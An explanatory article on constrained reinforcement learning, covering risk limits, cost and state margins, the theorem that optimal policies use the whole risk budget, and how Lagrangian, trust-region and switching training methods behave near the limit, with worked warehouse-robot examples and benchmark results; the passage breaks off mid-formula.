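# Reinforcement-learning policies at the edge of a safety constraint, and how they fare when conditions change

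## What is a risk limit in reinforcement learning, and what counts as margin?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers use it to train robots and to refine language models. Many of these uses also require safety. A delivery robot, for example, should be quick but should not hit people. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or risk, and sets a limit on its expected total. This limit is also called the risk budget. Where reward and safety conflict, the policy that earns the most reward within the limit uses the whole budget. A small change in its surroundings, or a small error in the estimate of its risk, can then put it over the limit.

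### The constrained problem

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent finds itself in some state, meaning a description of its situation, and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state, and it may include chance. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for each step and a cost limit d. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem in its standard form:

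maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where

J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Many experiments leave it out and add up the costs over an episode, which is one run of fixed length. E is the average over all the ways an episode can go, given chance in the starting state, the policy's choices and the dynamics. The expected cost J_c(π) therefore depends on the environment as well as the policy.

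In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue against replacing the limit with a penalty subtracted from the reward for every collision. A designer may know how many collisions are tolerable, but can't work out the right penalty from that number before training starts. The agent will be unsafe if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

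They also justify a fixed threshold by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. On that view, a policy just inside the limit is as good as one far inside it. This is reasonable as long as J_c is known exactly and conditions stay the same. Neither is true of a robot that leaves the simulator, so its margin, the distance from the limit, matters.

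Critics also object that a constraint only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to write a cost function that captures the harm. If that function is badly written, an agent can satisfy its limit and still be unsafe. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with reward functions.

For example, a warehouse robot might take one of two routes on each trip. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and causes 0.10 collisions on average, while the slow route earns 6 and causes 0.02. The limit is 0.05 expected collisions per trip. The robot's policy is the probability that it takes the fast route. Always taking the fast route causes twice the permitted collisions on average, and always taking the slow route stays 0.03 below the limit.

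### Four kinds of limit

The limit in a CMDP applies to an average, and a designer could choose to limit something else. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations, and Ray and colleagues mention a further one, the average of the worst outcomes. For the question of margin they fall into four kinds:

- A limit on expected total cost, J_c(π) ≤ d, as above.
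- A limit on the probability of a bad episode, or chance constraint. "Bad" can mean that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point, or that the episode's total cost passes some threshold.
- A limit on the average of the worst episodes. One ranks episodes by total cost, takes the worst fraction, say 1 per cent, and limits the mean cost within it. The technical name is conditional value at risk.
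- A limit at every step. The cost of each single step must stay under a threshold, either on average or with certainty.

Two imaginary robots show how much these can differ. Robot A has one collision on one trip in 20 and none on the others. Robot B has no collisions on 399 trips out of 400, but on the remaining trip it malfunctions and has 20.

| What the limit applies to | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
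| Expected collisions per trip | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a trip with any collision | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Average collisions in the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 5 |
| No collision at any step | broken | broken |

Both robots are exactly at the limit when expected collisions are capped at 0.05. B looks far better than the other robot under a chance constraint, but far worse under a limit on the worst trips.

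A limit of 0.05 on the expected number of collisions also caps the probability of a collision at 0.05, because the probability of at least one collision can never exceed the expected number. Wachi and colleagues therefore describe the expected-count limit as a conservative approximation of the chance constraint. A limit of 0.05 on the probability does not cap the expected number at 0.05. For example, a robot that crashes ten times on each of 4 trips in 100 has a collision probability of 0.04 and an expected count of 0.4. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about robotics, where the natural requirement is often a low probability of collision during an episode, and they extend their training method to cover such requirements directly.

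Limits at every step are common in work on planetary exploration and medical treatment, where one bad step can be fatal. If the total cost must stay within d in every episode, not just on average, that requirement can also be written as a limit at every step. The agent tracks its remaining budget, which starts at d and falls by the cost of each step, and no step may cost more than what remains. Wachi and colleagues note that constraints which must hold with certainty usually give greater safety but lower reward. Some designers therefore use a stricter kind of constraint to add margin.

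The first kind, a bound on expected cumulative cost, is the most common in practice. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper, calls it the most widely adopted approach in the field, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise found that most CMDP methods optimise cumulative cost. According to Wachi and colleagues, the common software libraries mostly implement either this bound or one that requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode.

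The limit used in benchmarks is also fairly standard. Safety Gym, released by Ray and colleagues, is a set of simulated worlds in which robots drive to goals, press buttons and push boxes among obstacles. The software supplies the costs, and the user chooses the kind of constraint and the limit. In their own experiments, Ray and colleagues set d = 25 on the expected undiscounted cost of a 1,000-step episode. By default, a step costs 1 if it involves an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so a policy that keeps this limit may still spend 25 steps in every 1,000 touching forbidden objects or standing in forbidden areas. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare algorithms at the same limit in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor to Safety Gym. Tomilin and colleagues also compare algorithms at this limit.

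These limits do restrict the agent. Ji and colleagues also ran PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, on 26 single-agent tasks. It exceeded the limit on all of them, by factors ranging from 1.3 to 38.

### Two kinds of margin

The word "margin" can mean two things in this setting. The cost margin is the limit minus the policy's expected cost:

cost margin = d − J_c(π)

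If the margin is positive, the policy has budget left. If it is zero, the policy meets the constraint with equality, and the constraint is called active. If it is negative, the policy breaks the limit. Fan and colleagues use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it the "constraint residual". They also point out that the limit is a one-sided condition, so a policy with a lot of slack and a policy with none both satisfy it.

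The state margin is how far the agent stays from dangerous situations, such as its distance in metres from the nearest obstacle. It can be measured for a single moment or trip, whereas the cost margin is calculated from a policy's average cost over all its trips.

A policy can have a large cost margin and a small state margin. Suppose a robot in Safety Gym drives past pillars at a distance of one centimetre, and only touching a pillar incurs a cost. If the robot never touches one, its cost margin is 25, the largest possible, but its state margin is one centimetre. If a worn wheel then pushes it two centimetres off course, towards the pillars, it scrapes every pillar it passes. With ten pillars in an episode and five steps of contact at each, the expected cost goes from 0 to 50, twice the limit. The jump is so large because the cost is all-or-nothing, and J_c stays at zero however close the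 robot comes without contact.

A robot can also keep a generous distance from obstacles and have no cost margin. A warehouse robot might stay at least a metre from every shelf but still hit someone on one trip in 20, because people step out from between the shelves faster than it can brake. If the limit is 0.05, the robot is exactly at it.

Designers can link the cost margin to physical distance through the cost function. Some costs in CRAX grow with the size of the violation, for instance with how deep the robot has gone into a hazard area or how far it has risen above a permitted height. These costs are still zero right up to the edge, so they do not distinguish a robot one centimetre outside the hazard area from one much farther away. But if the designer draws the hazard area half a metre wider than the real danger, a close pass incurs a cost, and the cost margin begins to reflect distance.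 J_c then includes near misses as well as collisions, so the limit needs a new value.

### What can change between training and use

J_c depends on the environment, so a cost margin measured in training holds only for the training conditions. A difference between those conditions and the conditions of use is called distribution shift. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) classifies these shifts by the part of the decision process they affect.

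The dynamics are the most familiar case. Friction, mass and motor strength in a simulator never quite match the real machine, and the real world also changes over time, as when floors get wet or other drivers behave in new ways. Actuators may also deliver a different action from the one the policy chose, because of noise, limited power or a fault. Some benchmarks deliberately include such changes. For example, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers add repeatable disturbances to a robot's control inputs, state measurements and inertial properties.

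A change in the starting situations can push a policy over its limit even if the physics stays the same. Suppose a policy has an expected cost of 10 in open layouts and 85 in cluttered ones, and one layout in five is cluttered. The average is 25, which is the benchmark limit. If two layouts in five are cluttered, the same policy averages 40. Safety Gym randomizes its layouts at the start of every episode, so the agent has to cope with variety, but the average still depends on how often each kind of layout appears. Tomilin and colleagues define their limit so that it must hold from every starting state, which would rule this problem out, but their experiments, like most, check the mean over evaluation episodes.

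Sensor errors work differently, because the policy acts on the observed state, but what happens next depends on the true state. A robot with a dirty lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, may apply a good rule to the wrong position. Policies with small state margins are the most exposed to these errors.

Length of operation gets less attention than it should. A total cost of 25 over 1,000 steps averages 0.025 per step, and at that rate a 2,000-step episode has a total cost of 50. A discounted limit can hide this increase. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for less than 1 per cent of the same cost at the start, so an agent can run for twice as long and have twice as many collisions with hardly any change in its discounted cost. A per-trip limit doesn't account for the number of trips. If the warehouse robot is allowed 0.05 collisions per trip, it could have one collision a day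 or ten, depending on how many trips it makes.

The last item comes from measurement rather than from a change in the world. Nobody observes J_c(π) directly, so training algorithms estimate it from a finite number of runs, often with the help of a cost critic, a learned function that predicts future cost. For their own training method, Mestres and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy can exceed its limit during training. If the starting policy is safe, then with high probability the excess is no larger than a term for the bias of the estimators plus a sampling error. More runs shrink the sampling error but not the bias term. Even the sampling error can be large in ordinary experiments. Tomilin and colleagues, for example, average over 128 evaluation episodes. A warehouse robot with a true rate of 0.05 collisions per trip, and never more than one collision on a trip, would have about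 6 collisions in 128 trips, but chance alone could easily make it 4 or 9. The measured rate could then be anywhere from 0.03, which looks like a comfortable margin, to 0.07, which looks like a clear violation.

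## Why does the best policy use the whole limit?

A policy with no cost margin has no room for such changes and errors, and the best policy in the warehouse example has none. Call p the probability that the robot takes the fast route. Then

expected reward = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

expected collisions = 0.10p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.08p

Average earnings and collisions both rise with p, so the robot should take the fast route as often as the limit allows. Solving 0.02 + 0.08p = 0.05 gives p = 0.375. The best policy therefore takes the fast route on 37.5% of trips, earns 7.5 on average and causes 0.05 collisions per trip, the full limit.

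This is easy to see when there is only one decision to make. A robot in a simulator makes thousands, and its expected reward is a complicated function of its action probabilities. The conclusion still holds under fairly mild conditions, and Fan and colleagues give a short proof that relies on describing a policy by where it spends its time.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy π lists, for every state s and action a, the share of time the agent spends in s taking a:

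ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over all steps t of γᵗ Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. Later steps count for less, as they do in the expected reward, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to 1.

Expected reward and expected cost are then simple sums over states and actions:

J_r(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the sum of ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a)

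J_c(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the sum of ρ_π(s, a) c(s, a)

The rewards r(s, a) and costs c(s, a) are fixed numbers, so both sums are linear in ρ. If one occupancy measure is the average of two others, its reward and cost are the averages of theirs.

The proof also needs the set of occupancy measures to be convex, which means that every weighted average of two of them is again the occupancy measure of some policy. This is true because the time spent in a state must match the time that flows into it:

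sum over a of ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ₀(s′) + γ × sum over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a)

Here μ₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. Every policy's occupancy measure satisfies these equations. Conversely, any non-negative ρ that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of the policy that chooses a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total time in s. The equations are linear, so a weighted average of two solutions is also a solution.

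Averaging two policies' occupancy measures is different from averaging their action probabilities. Suppose a robot at a junction can enter an aisle or a hall, and can drive fast or slowly in the hall. One policy always takes the aisle, but would drive slowly in the hall. The other always takes the hall and drives fast. If the robot follows each policy on half its trips, which averages their occupancy measures, it drives fast through the hall on half of all trips. If it averages their action probabilities instead, it enters the hall on half its trips and drives fast on half of those, or a quarter of all trips. Only averaging the occupancy measures gives the average of the two policies' rewards and costs.

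### The proof

Fan and colleagues state the theorem for a CMDP with finitely many states and actions. It has two conditions. At least one policy must keep the limit, and every policy with the highest possible reward, cost ignored, must break it. Then every optimal policy for the constrained problem has J_c(π) = d. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose some optimal policy π* has budget left, so that J_c(π*) < d.
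2. Take a policy π_r that earns the highest reward of all when cost is ignored. By assumption J_c(π_r) > d. It must also earn strictly more than π*, because otherwise π* would be a reward maximiser that keeps the limit, and the second condition rules that out.
3. Mix the two occupancy measures, with weight w on π_r and 1 − w on π*. By convexity some policy has this mixture as its occupancy measure.
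4. By linearity, the mixture earns more than π* for any w above zero. Its cost stays within d as long as w is at most (d − J_c(π*)) / (J_c(π_r) − J_c(π*)), which is a positive number because π* has margin.
5. So a permitted policy earns more than π*, and π* was not optimal.

Suppose a policy in the warehouse takes the fast route on 20% of trips. It earns 6.8 and causes 0.036 collisions, which leaves a margin of 0.014. Always taking the fast route causes 0.10 collisions, or 0.064 more. The largest weight that can be given to always taking the fast route is therefore 0.014 / 0.064, or about 0.22, which raises the share of fast trips to exactly 37.5%.

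The converse of the theorem is false, because a policy can use the whole limit without being the best. A robot that always takes the slow route but drives carelessly could also cause 0.05 collisions per trip, and it would earn only 6.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) gave an earlier form of the result in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They call a policy tempting if it gets more reward than the best policy within the limit, so every tempting policy breaks the limit. A problem is tempting if it has at least one tempting policy. When a policy with the highest possible reward exists, this definition of a tempting problem matches the second condition of the theorem.

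Liu and colleagues' proof uses a weighted coin instead of occupancy measures. The agent tosses the coin before each episode to decide whether to follow the tempting policy or the supposed optimum until the episode ends. The designer can weight the coin so that the average cost is exactly d, and the average reward is then higher than the supposed optimum's. The proof doesn't assume finitely many states, but the agent has to remember the result of the toss, so the lemma covers an enlarged class of policies with that memory. Liu and colleagues add that the memory is unnecessary in most environments, because some ordinary policy has a cost of exactly d, but that alone wouldn't show that the best ordinary policy has this cost. For finite problems, convexity shows that it does, because an ordinary policy exists with the same average occupancy as the coin-tossing one.

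### The multiplier

V(d) is the highest reward possible under the limit d. The multiplier is the slope of V, the rate at which this reward grows as the limit rises. In the warehouse, raising the limit by 0.01 lets the robot take the fast route on another 12.5% of trips, which adds 0.5 to the reward, so the multiplier is 50 reward per expected collision.

| Cost limit | Trips by the fast route | Best reward | Cost margin | Multiplier |
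|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 12.5% | 6.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 37.5% | 7.5 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.08 | 75% | 9 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.12 | 100% | 10 | 0.02 | 0 |

With more choices, the multiplier usually falls in stages as the limit rises. If a third route earned 8 and caused 0.04 collisions, the robot would first replace slow trips with trips on this route, gaining 100 reward per additional collision, and only then start using the fast route, gaining about 33. In general V is concave, meaning that extra budget never becomes more valuable as the limit rises. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this by mixing occupancy measures again. Mixing the best policies for two limits gives a policy that meets the average of the two limits and earns the average of the two rewards. The best policy for that average limit earns at least as much.

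Many training algorithms use the multiplier as a penalty. They maximise the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) + λ(d − J_c(π))

in which λ ≥ 0 is the price of each unit of cost. For any λ, the highest value of L is at least as large as the best reward in the constrained problem. Paternain and colleagues show that at the right price λ* the two are equal, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has a positive cost margin. The technical name for this equality is a zero duality gap. Altman had earlier proved a similar result for linear programs that describe CMDPs with countably many states.

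If the two are equal, then for an optimal policy π*

J_r(π*) = max L(π, λ*) ≥ J_r(π*) + λ*(d − J_c(π*))

The last term therefore can't be positive. It can't be negative either, because the price is at least zero and π* keeps the limit. So

λ*(d − J_c(π*)) = 0

This is complementary slackness, meaning that either the multiplier or the cost margin is zero. In a tempting problem the multiplier can't be zero, because L would then be the plain reward, and its maximum would be higher than anything a permitted policy can earn. So the margin must be zero, as in the mixing proof.

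Concavity also shows that policies close to the optimum are close to the limit. A policy with cost margin m also meets the stricter limit d − m, so it can't earn more than V(d − m), which is at most V(d) − λ*m. If its reward is within e of the best, then its margin is at most e/λ*. A warehouse robot that earns at least 7.4 has a margin of at most 0.002 collisions per trip.

Fan and colleagues add a local version for policies with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of expected reward and expected cost, the directions in which small parameter changes raise each of them fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, a small step along g_c uses up some margin and gains reward at the rate

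⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²

where ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients and ‖g_c‖ is the length of g_c. In the warehouse the only parameter is p, so the rate is 4 × 0.08 / 0.08² = 50, equal to the multiplier. The rate can also be negative. A robot that bumps into shelves because it steers badly gains nothing from bumping into more of them, so unused budget doesn't always mean lost reward near the current policy.

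Knowing the multiplier is not always enough to find the best policy. When the multiplier sets a penalty of 50 per collision, the fast route is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the slow route is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Every mixture of the two is also worth 5, so maximising the penalised reward does not single out the mixture with 37.5% fast trips. With a penalty of 49, the robot maximises the penalised reward by always taking the fast route, which causes twice the permitted collisions, and with a penalty of 51 it does so by always taking the slow route.

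*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same difficulty in a patrol task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another region between them. No fixed weighting of the three goals guarantees a policy that meets the requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep adjusting the weights while the agent operates. In the warehouse, this would mean raising the collision penalty when there are more collisions than the limit allows and lowering it when there are fewer, so that the robot switches between routes. They prove that, under their assumptions, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one and the reward comes close to the best possible.

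### Where the result can fail

The theorem doesn't apply if the reward maximiser already keeps the limit. In the last row of the table, for example, the limit is 0.12, and the robot always takes the fast route and stays 0.02 below it. Liu and colleagues point out that raising the limit far enough stops any problem from being tempting, after which an ordinary algorithm that ignores cost will do. PPO often broke the limit in the tests by Ji and colleagues, which suggests that reward and safety conflict in most of the usual benchmarks. It doesn't prove this, because PPO may not have found the highest-reward policy on each task.

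Requiring a deterministic policy can also leave part of the limit unused. If the warehouse robot must take the same route on every trip, only the slow route is permitted. The robot then earns 6 instead of 7.5 and stays 0.03 below the limit. The size of this margin depends on which routes happen to exist. If the limit were 0.02, the same policy would have no margin.

Designers may well want to ban random choices, because deterministic policies are more predictable. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, but McMahan's method finds policies that are close to the best.

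For physical robots, though, the ban often makes no difference to the margin. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) show in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* that deterministic policies can achieve every combination of expected reward and expected cost that random ones can, provided that states are continuous and no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action. Random variation in the environment then replaces the coin. Suppose the robot starts each trip somewhere along a ten-metre loading dock, with every position equally likely and no effect on either route. A deterministic rule that sends it down the fast route whenever it starts in the first 3.75 metres produces fast trips 37.5% of the time. Rozada and colleagues consider the condition mild because physical systems usually have some random disturbance.

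The trained policy may also belong to a class that doesn't contain the optimum. If the robot's software could set the share of fast trips only to 0, 25 or 50%, the best permitted setting would be 25%, with a reward of 7 and a margin of 0.01. Neural networks have the same problem, though less obviously, because a network of a given size can't represent every policy. Fan and colleagues show that the theorem also holds for any class whose best permitted policy earns as much as the best permitted policy overall, but they don't claim it for other classes.

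A large network's best permitted policy should come close to using the whole limit. Paternain and colleagues prove that if a network can match a policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, its occupancy measure differs from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99 that is 100ε, so the match must be tight when the agent has to plan far ahead. They conclude that a flexible enough network loses arbitrarily little reward, so by the bound e/λ*, the margin of its best permitted policy is small too. This does not establish whether training finds that policy.

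### Averages and single episodes

The equality J_c(π) = d holds only for the average over episodes, as Liu and colleagues stress. For example, a randomized policy with a cost of 5 in 80% of episodes and 105 in the rest has an average cost of 25, so it is exactly at a limit of 25.

The coin argument also works for some other kinds of limit. If the limit is on the probability of a bad episode, the mixture's probability is the weighted average of the two policies' probabilities, so the best policy in a tempting problem again uses the whole limit. The same is true if the limit is on the mean cost of the worst 1% of episodes. As the weight on the tempting policy grows, this mean can rise faster than a weighted average, but it rises continuously from its starting value, so a small enough weight keeps the mixture within the limit.

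The mixing argument fails if the limit must hold with certainty, because even one forbidden episode in a million is then too many, so no weight above zero is small enough. A robot whose total cost must stay within 25 in every episode has to avoid any risk that could take it over, so its average cost can end up well below 25. With several expected-cost limits, such as one for collisions and one for battery use, the argument shows only that the best policy reaches at least one of them.

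### Why a zero margin is not a mistake

A warehouse policy that takes the fast route on 35% of trips earns 7.4 and causes 0.048 collisions. The optimal policy earns 0.1 more but leaves no margin. Both stay within the limit, and the CMDP ranks such policies only by reward, so the one with no margin ranks higher. An algorithm that finds it has solved the problem correctly. A designer who would rather give up 0.1 of reward for the extra margin has a preference that the model doesn't include.

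Adding a preference for staying below the limit means changing the problem, for instance by lowering the limit from 0.05 to 0.048. The best policy for the new problem uses all of the new limit, which leaves a margin of 0.002 below the old one.

Researchers draw opposite lessons from the same equation. Fan and colleagues treat unused budget as a sign that the agent could often collect more reward, and their training method moves a policy's expected cost towards the limit, whether it starts above or below. Liu and colleagues infer that the optimal policy is vulnerable, and test trained policies by adding errors to the agent's observations. Fan and colleagues judge a policy by its expected cost under the training conditions, while Liu and colleagues also examine how that cost changes when the agent misreads its surroundings.

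## Do trained policies really end at the limit?

The theorem describes the best policy, but a training run can end with a policy whose cost is below or above the limit. The result depends on how the algorithm trades reward against cost and how well it estimates both.

### Lagrangian methods

Lagrangian methods adjust λ, the penalty on cost, as training goes on. After each batch of episodes the update is

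λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. It stops changing only if the cost equals the limit, or if λ is zero and the cost is within the limit. With λ at zero, though, the policy trains on reward alone. In a tempting problem this eventually takes it over the limit, unless training gets stuck, and the penalty starts to rise again. A run that keeps improving can therefore settle only where the cost margin is zero.

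Many runs don't settle at all. Suppose that in the warehouse the share of fast trips, p, and the penalty both change gradually:

rate of change of p = a(4 − 0.08λ)

rate of change of λ = η(0.08p − 0.03)

Here a is the policy's learning rate. Both rates are zero at the optimum, where p = 0.375 and λ = 50. But suppose the robot starts with the right share of fast trips and a penalty of 40, which is too low. It takes more fast trips and goes over the limit, so λ rises. When λ reaches 50 the robot stops adding fast trips, but it is still over the limit, so λ keeps rising. By the time collisions are back to 0.05 per trip, λ is 60, and the robot goes on cutting fast trips until it is well under the limit. Combining the two equations gives

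acceleration of p = −0.0064aη(p − 0.375)

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so the swings never die out. The average cost over a full swing equals the limit, but the policy a designer saves at the end could come from any point in the swing.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses control theory to explain the problem. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control, so it reacts late. In one of the paper's runs, with a limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Curvature in the reward and cost functions can damp these oscillations, but in the warehouse both functions are straight lines, so there is no damping.

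Stooke and colleagues' remedy is PID control, which adds two terms to the multiplier. The proportional term depends on the current violation, and the derivative term on how fast the cost is changing. In the warehouse, a proportional term of strength K acts as friction, adding −0.0064aK times the rate of change of p to the acceleration. The derivative term helps the multiplier respond to a violation before it grows, though they warn that it may cause instability. Both terms vanish once the cost is steady at the limit, so PID control damps the swings but leaves the resting point unchanged, with no margin.

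It is uncertain how much PID control helps in practice. Stooke and colleagues report far fewer violations, but *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training, even after much tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised problem with a single multiplier, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller to reduce the instability.

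In *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), both kinds of Lagrangian training mostly ended with costs close to the limit. The paper compares algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. In the table, PPO-Lag is PPO with the plain multiplier update, CPPO-PID uses PID control, and CPO is a trust-region method. CSPO, the paper's own method, adds a correction to the multiplier while the policy is over the limit. Each cell gives the final cost, with the reward in brackets.

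| Task | PPO-Lag | CPPO-PID | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 24.3 (3,134) | 25.3 (3,190) | 19.6 (3,056) | 24.5 (3,232) |
| Humanoid | 25.5 (6,415) | 26.4 (6,417) | 18.3 (6,213) | 18.0 (6,497) |
| Hopper | 22.6 (607) | 21.4 (1,579) | 28.1 (1,639) | 7.1 (1,692) |
| CarButton | 25.8 (0.52) | 32.7 (−1.36) | 33.3 (0.85) | 23.4 (0.70) |
| CarGoal | 26.8 (27.70) | 24.6 (6.23) | 27.4 (26.67) | 24.0 (27.11) |
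| PointButton | 24.1 (9.05) | 24.0 (1.39) | 25.0 (7.02) | 24.4 (10.15) |
| PointGoal | 22.0 (21.78) | 25.1 (6.36) | 26.9 (22.58) | 23.7 (23.79) |

PPO-Lag ended within 3 of the limit on eight of the nine tasks and over the limit on four, so a policy "at the limit" is often slightly past it. These figures are averages over five runs and the last 100 rounds of training, so they can hide swings within a run.

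Policies that ended closer to the limit did not reliably get more reward. On PointGoal, CPPO-PID ended 0.1 from the limit but got just over a quarter of CSPO's reward. On Hopper, CSPO left most of the budget unused and still got more reward than the other three. Neither result contradicts the theorem, since these policies are not necessarily optimal.

### Trust-region methods

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no slowly changing penalty. Each update selects the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that are close to the current policy and satisfy

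J_c(current policy) + predicted change in cost ≤ d

The prediction comes from the cost advantage, which is how much more an action costs than the policy's average action in the same state. The requirement to stay close to the current policy, known as the trust region, keeps the prediction accurate. If the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, an update may raise the predicted cost by as much as 5. A warehouse robot that can change its share of fast trips by at most five percentage points per update would go from 20% to 25%, 30%, 35% and then 37.5%, where it would stop.

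This works exactly in the warehouse because cost there is a linear function of p, but a neural network's predictions are only approximate. Stooke and colleagues say CPO guarantees that the policy nearly satisfies the limit at every update. In the table, CPO finished below the limit on two tasks, at the limit on one and above it on four.

In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that CPO kept an episode's cost within 25 in only 26% of late-training episodes on PointGoal and CarGoal, 58% on CarCircle and 78% on PointCircle. These percentages alone don't prove that CPO's average cost exceeded the limit, but they also report frequent and sustained violations of the limit on average cost, especially on CarGoal.

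In the CarGoal tests in *Saute RL*, PID-Lagrangian training had an average cost of 13.7, but one episode in ten cost 48 or more.

### Methods that switch between reward and cost

CRPO switches between two kinds of update instead of using a penalty. Updates raise reward while the policy's estimated cost is within the limit, and lower cost while the estimate is over it. If each update changes the warehouse robot's share of fast trips by five percentage points, the robot ends up alternating between 35% fast trips, with 0.048 collisions per trip, and 40%, with 0.052.

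Unequal steps can produce a margin that the rule doesn't require. Suppose cost updates cut the share by 20 points and reward updates still raise it by five. The share then cycles through 40, 20, 25, 30 and 35%, and the robot's average cost is 0.044. Four of the five policies in this cycle have budget left.

Fan and colleagues found such a gap on a PointGoal task, where a simple robot drives to goals among hazards. They compared their own method, BSPG (boundary-seeking policy gradient), with two baselines, CRPO and ESPO. ESPO adjusts its updates to the angle between the reward and cost gradients. Both baselines settled well inside the limit, while BSPG stayed near it and earned the most reward. The experiment doesn't isolate why the baselines stopped short of the limit.

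BSPG's update has two parts. The first is the reward gradient with its component along the cost gradient removed, so that a small step raises reward without changing cost. The second moves cost towards the limit from either side, in proportion to its distance from the limit. Fan and colleagues prove that this distance shrinks to zero if the gradients are exact, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the cost gradient never becomes zero. The proof doesn't cover the practical version, which estimates the gradients and the cost from samples.

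Raising cost to the limit is useful only where higher cost brings higher reward. If the warehouse rewards were reversed, so that the slow route earned 10 and the fast route 6, the best policy would always take the slow route and leave a margin of 0.03. BSPG would still raise the share of fast trips to 37.5%, and the reward would fall to 8.5. Under a Lagrangian method, λ would fall to zero and the policy would keep the margin. Fan and colleagues designed BSPG for tempting problems, but a designer may not know in advance whether a problem is tempting.

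Their evidence is also limited to one task, with no test under changed conditions, and they acknowledge that it doesn't establish a general ranking.

SteinGate also switches between reward and cost, but it uses the whole distribution of episode costs instead of the average. It divides each episode's cost by the limit and counts anything over the limit as 1. It then compares the results with a reference distribution that the designer chose as acceptable. If the resulting bound on risk is low enough, the next update raises reward; otherwise, it only cuts cost. The updates come from CPO.

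The reference distribution includes a margin below the limit. For episodes that incur some cost but stay under the limit, the default is a beta distribution with a mean of two-sevenths of the limit, or about 7 when the limit is 25. Chemingui and colleagues found that a stricter reference, with a mean of one-eleventh of the limit (about 2.3), led to lower reward.

When trained on PointGoal with cost limits of 25 and 40, SteinGate settled at a cost strictly below the limit. With a limit of 10, its cost fluctuated around 10, with small violations. It therefore left no margin at the strictest limit, where a designer would probably want one most.

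With the limit set at 25, 98.7% of SteinGate's late-training episodes on PointGoal stayed within it, and those episodes earned an average reward of 9.77. CPO stayed within the limit in 26% of its episodes, which averaged 19.21. The difference in reward was much smaller on PointCircle, where SteinGate earned 46.15 and CPO 47.16, so the amount of reward lost to such caution depends heavily on the task.

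### Penalties that start before the limit

Another approach is to change the training objective so that unused budget earns a bonus. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many methods are unstable near the limit because the penalty starts abruptly after a violation. Their method, IP3O, uses a smoother penalty. With x = J_c − d, it is

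k × x if the policy is at or over the limit

k × α(exp(x/α) − 1) if it is under

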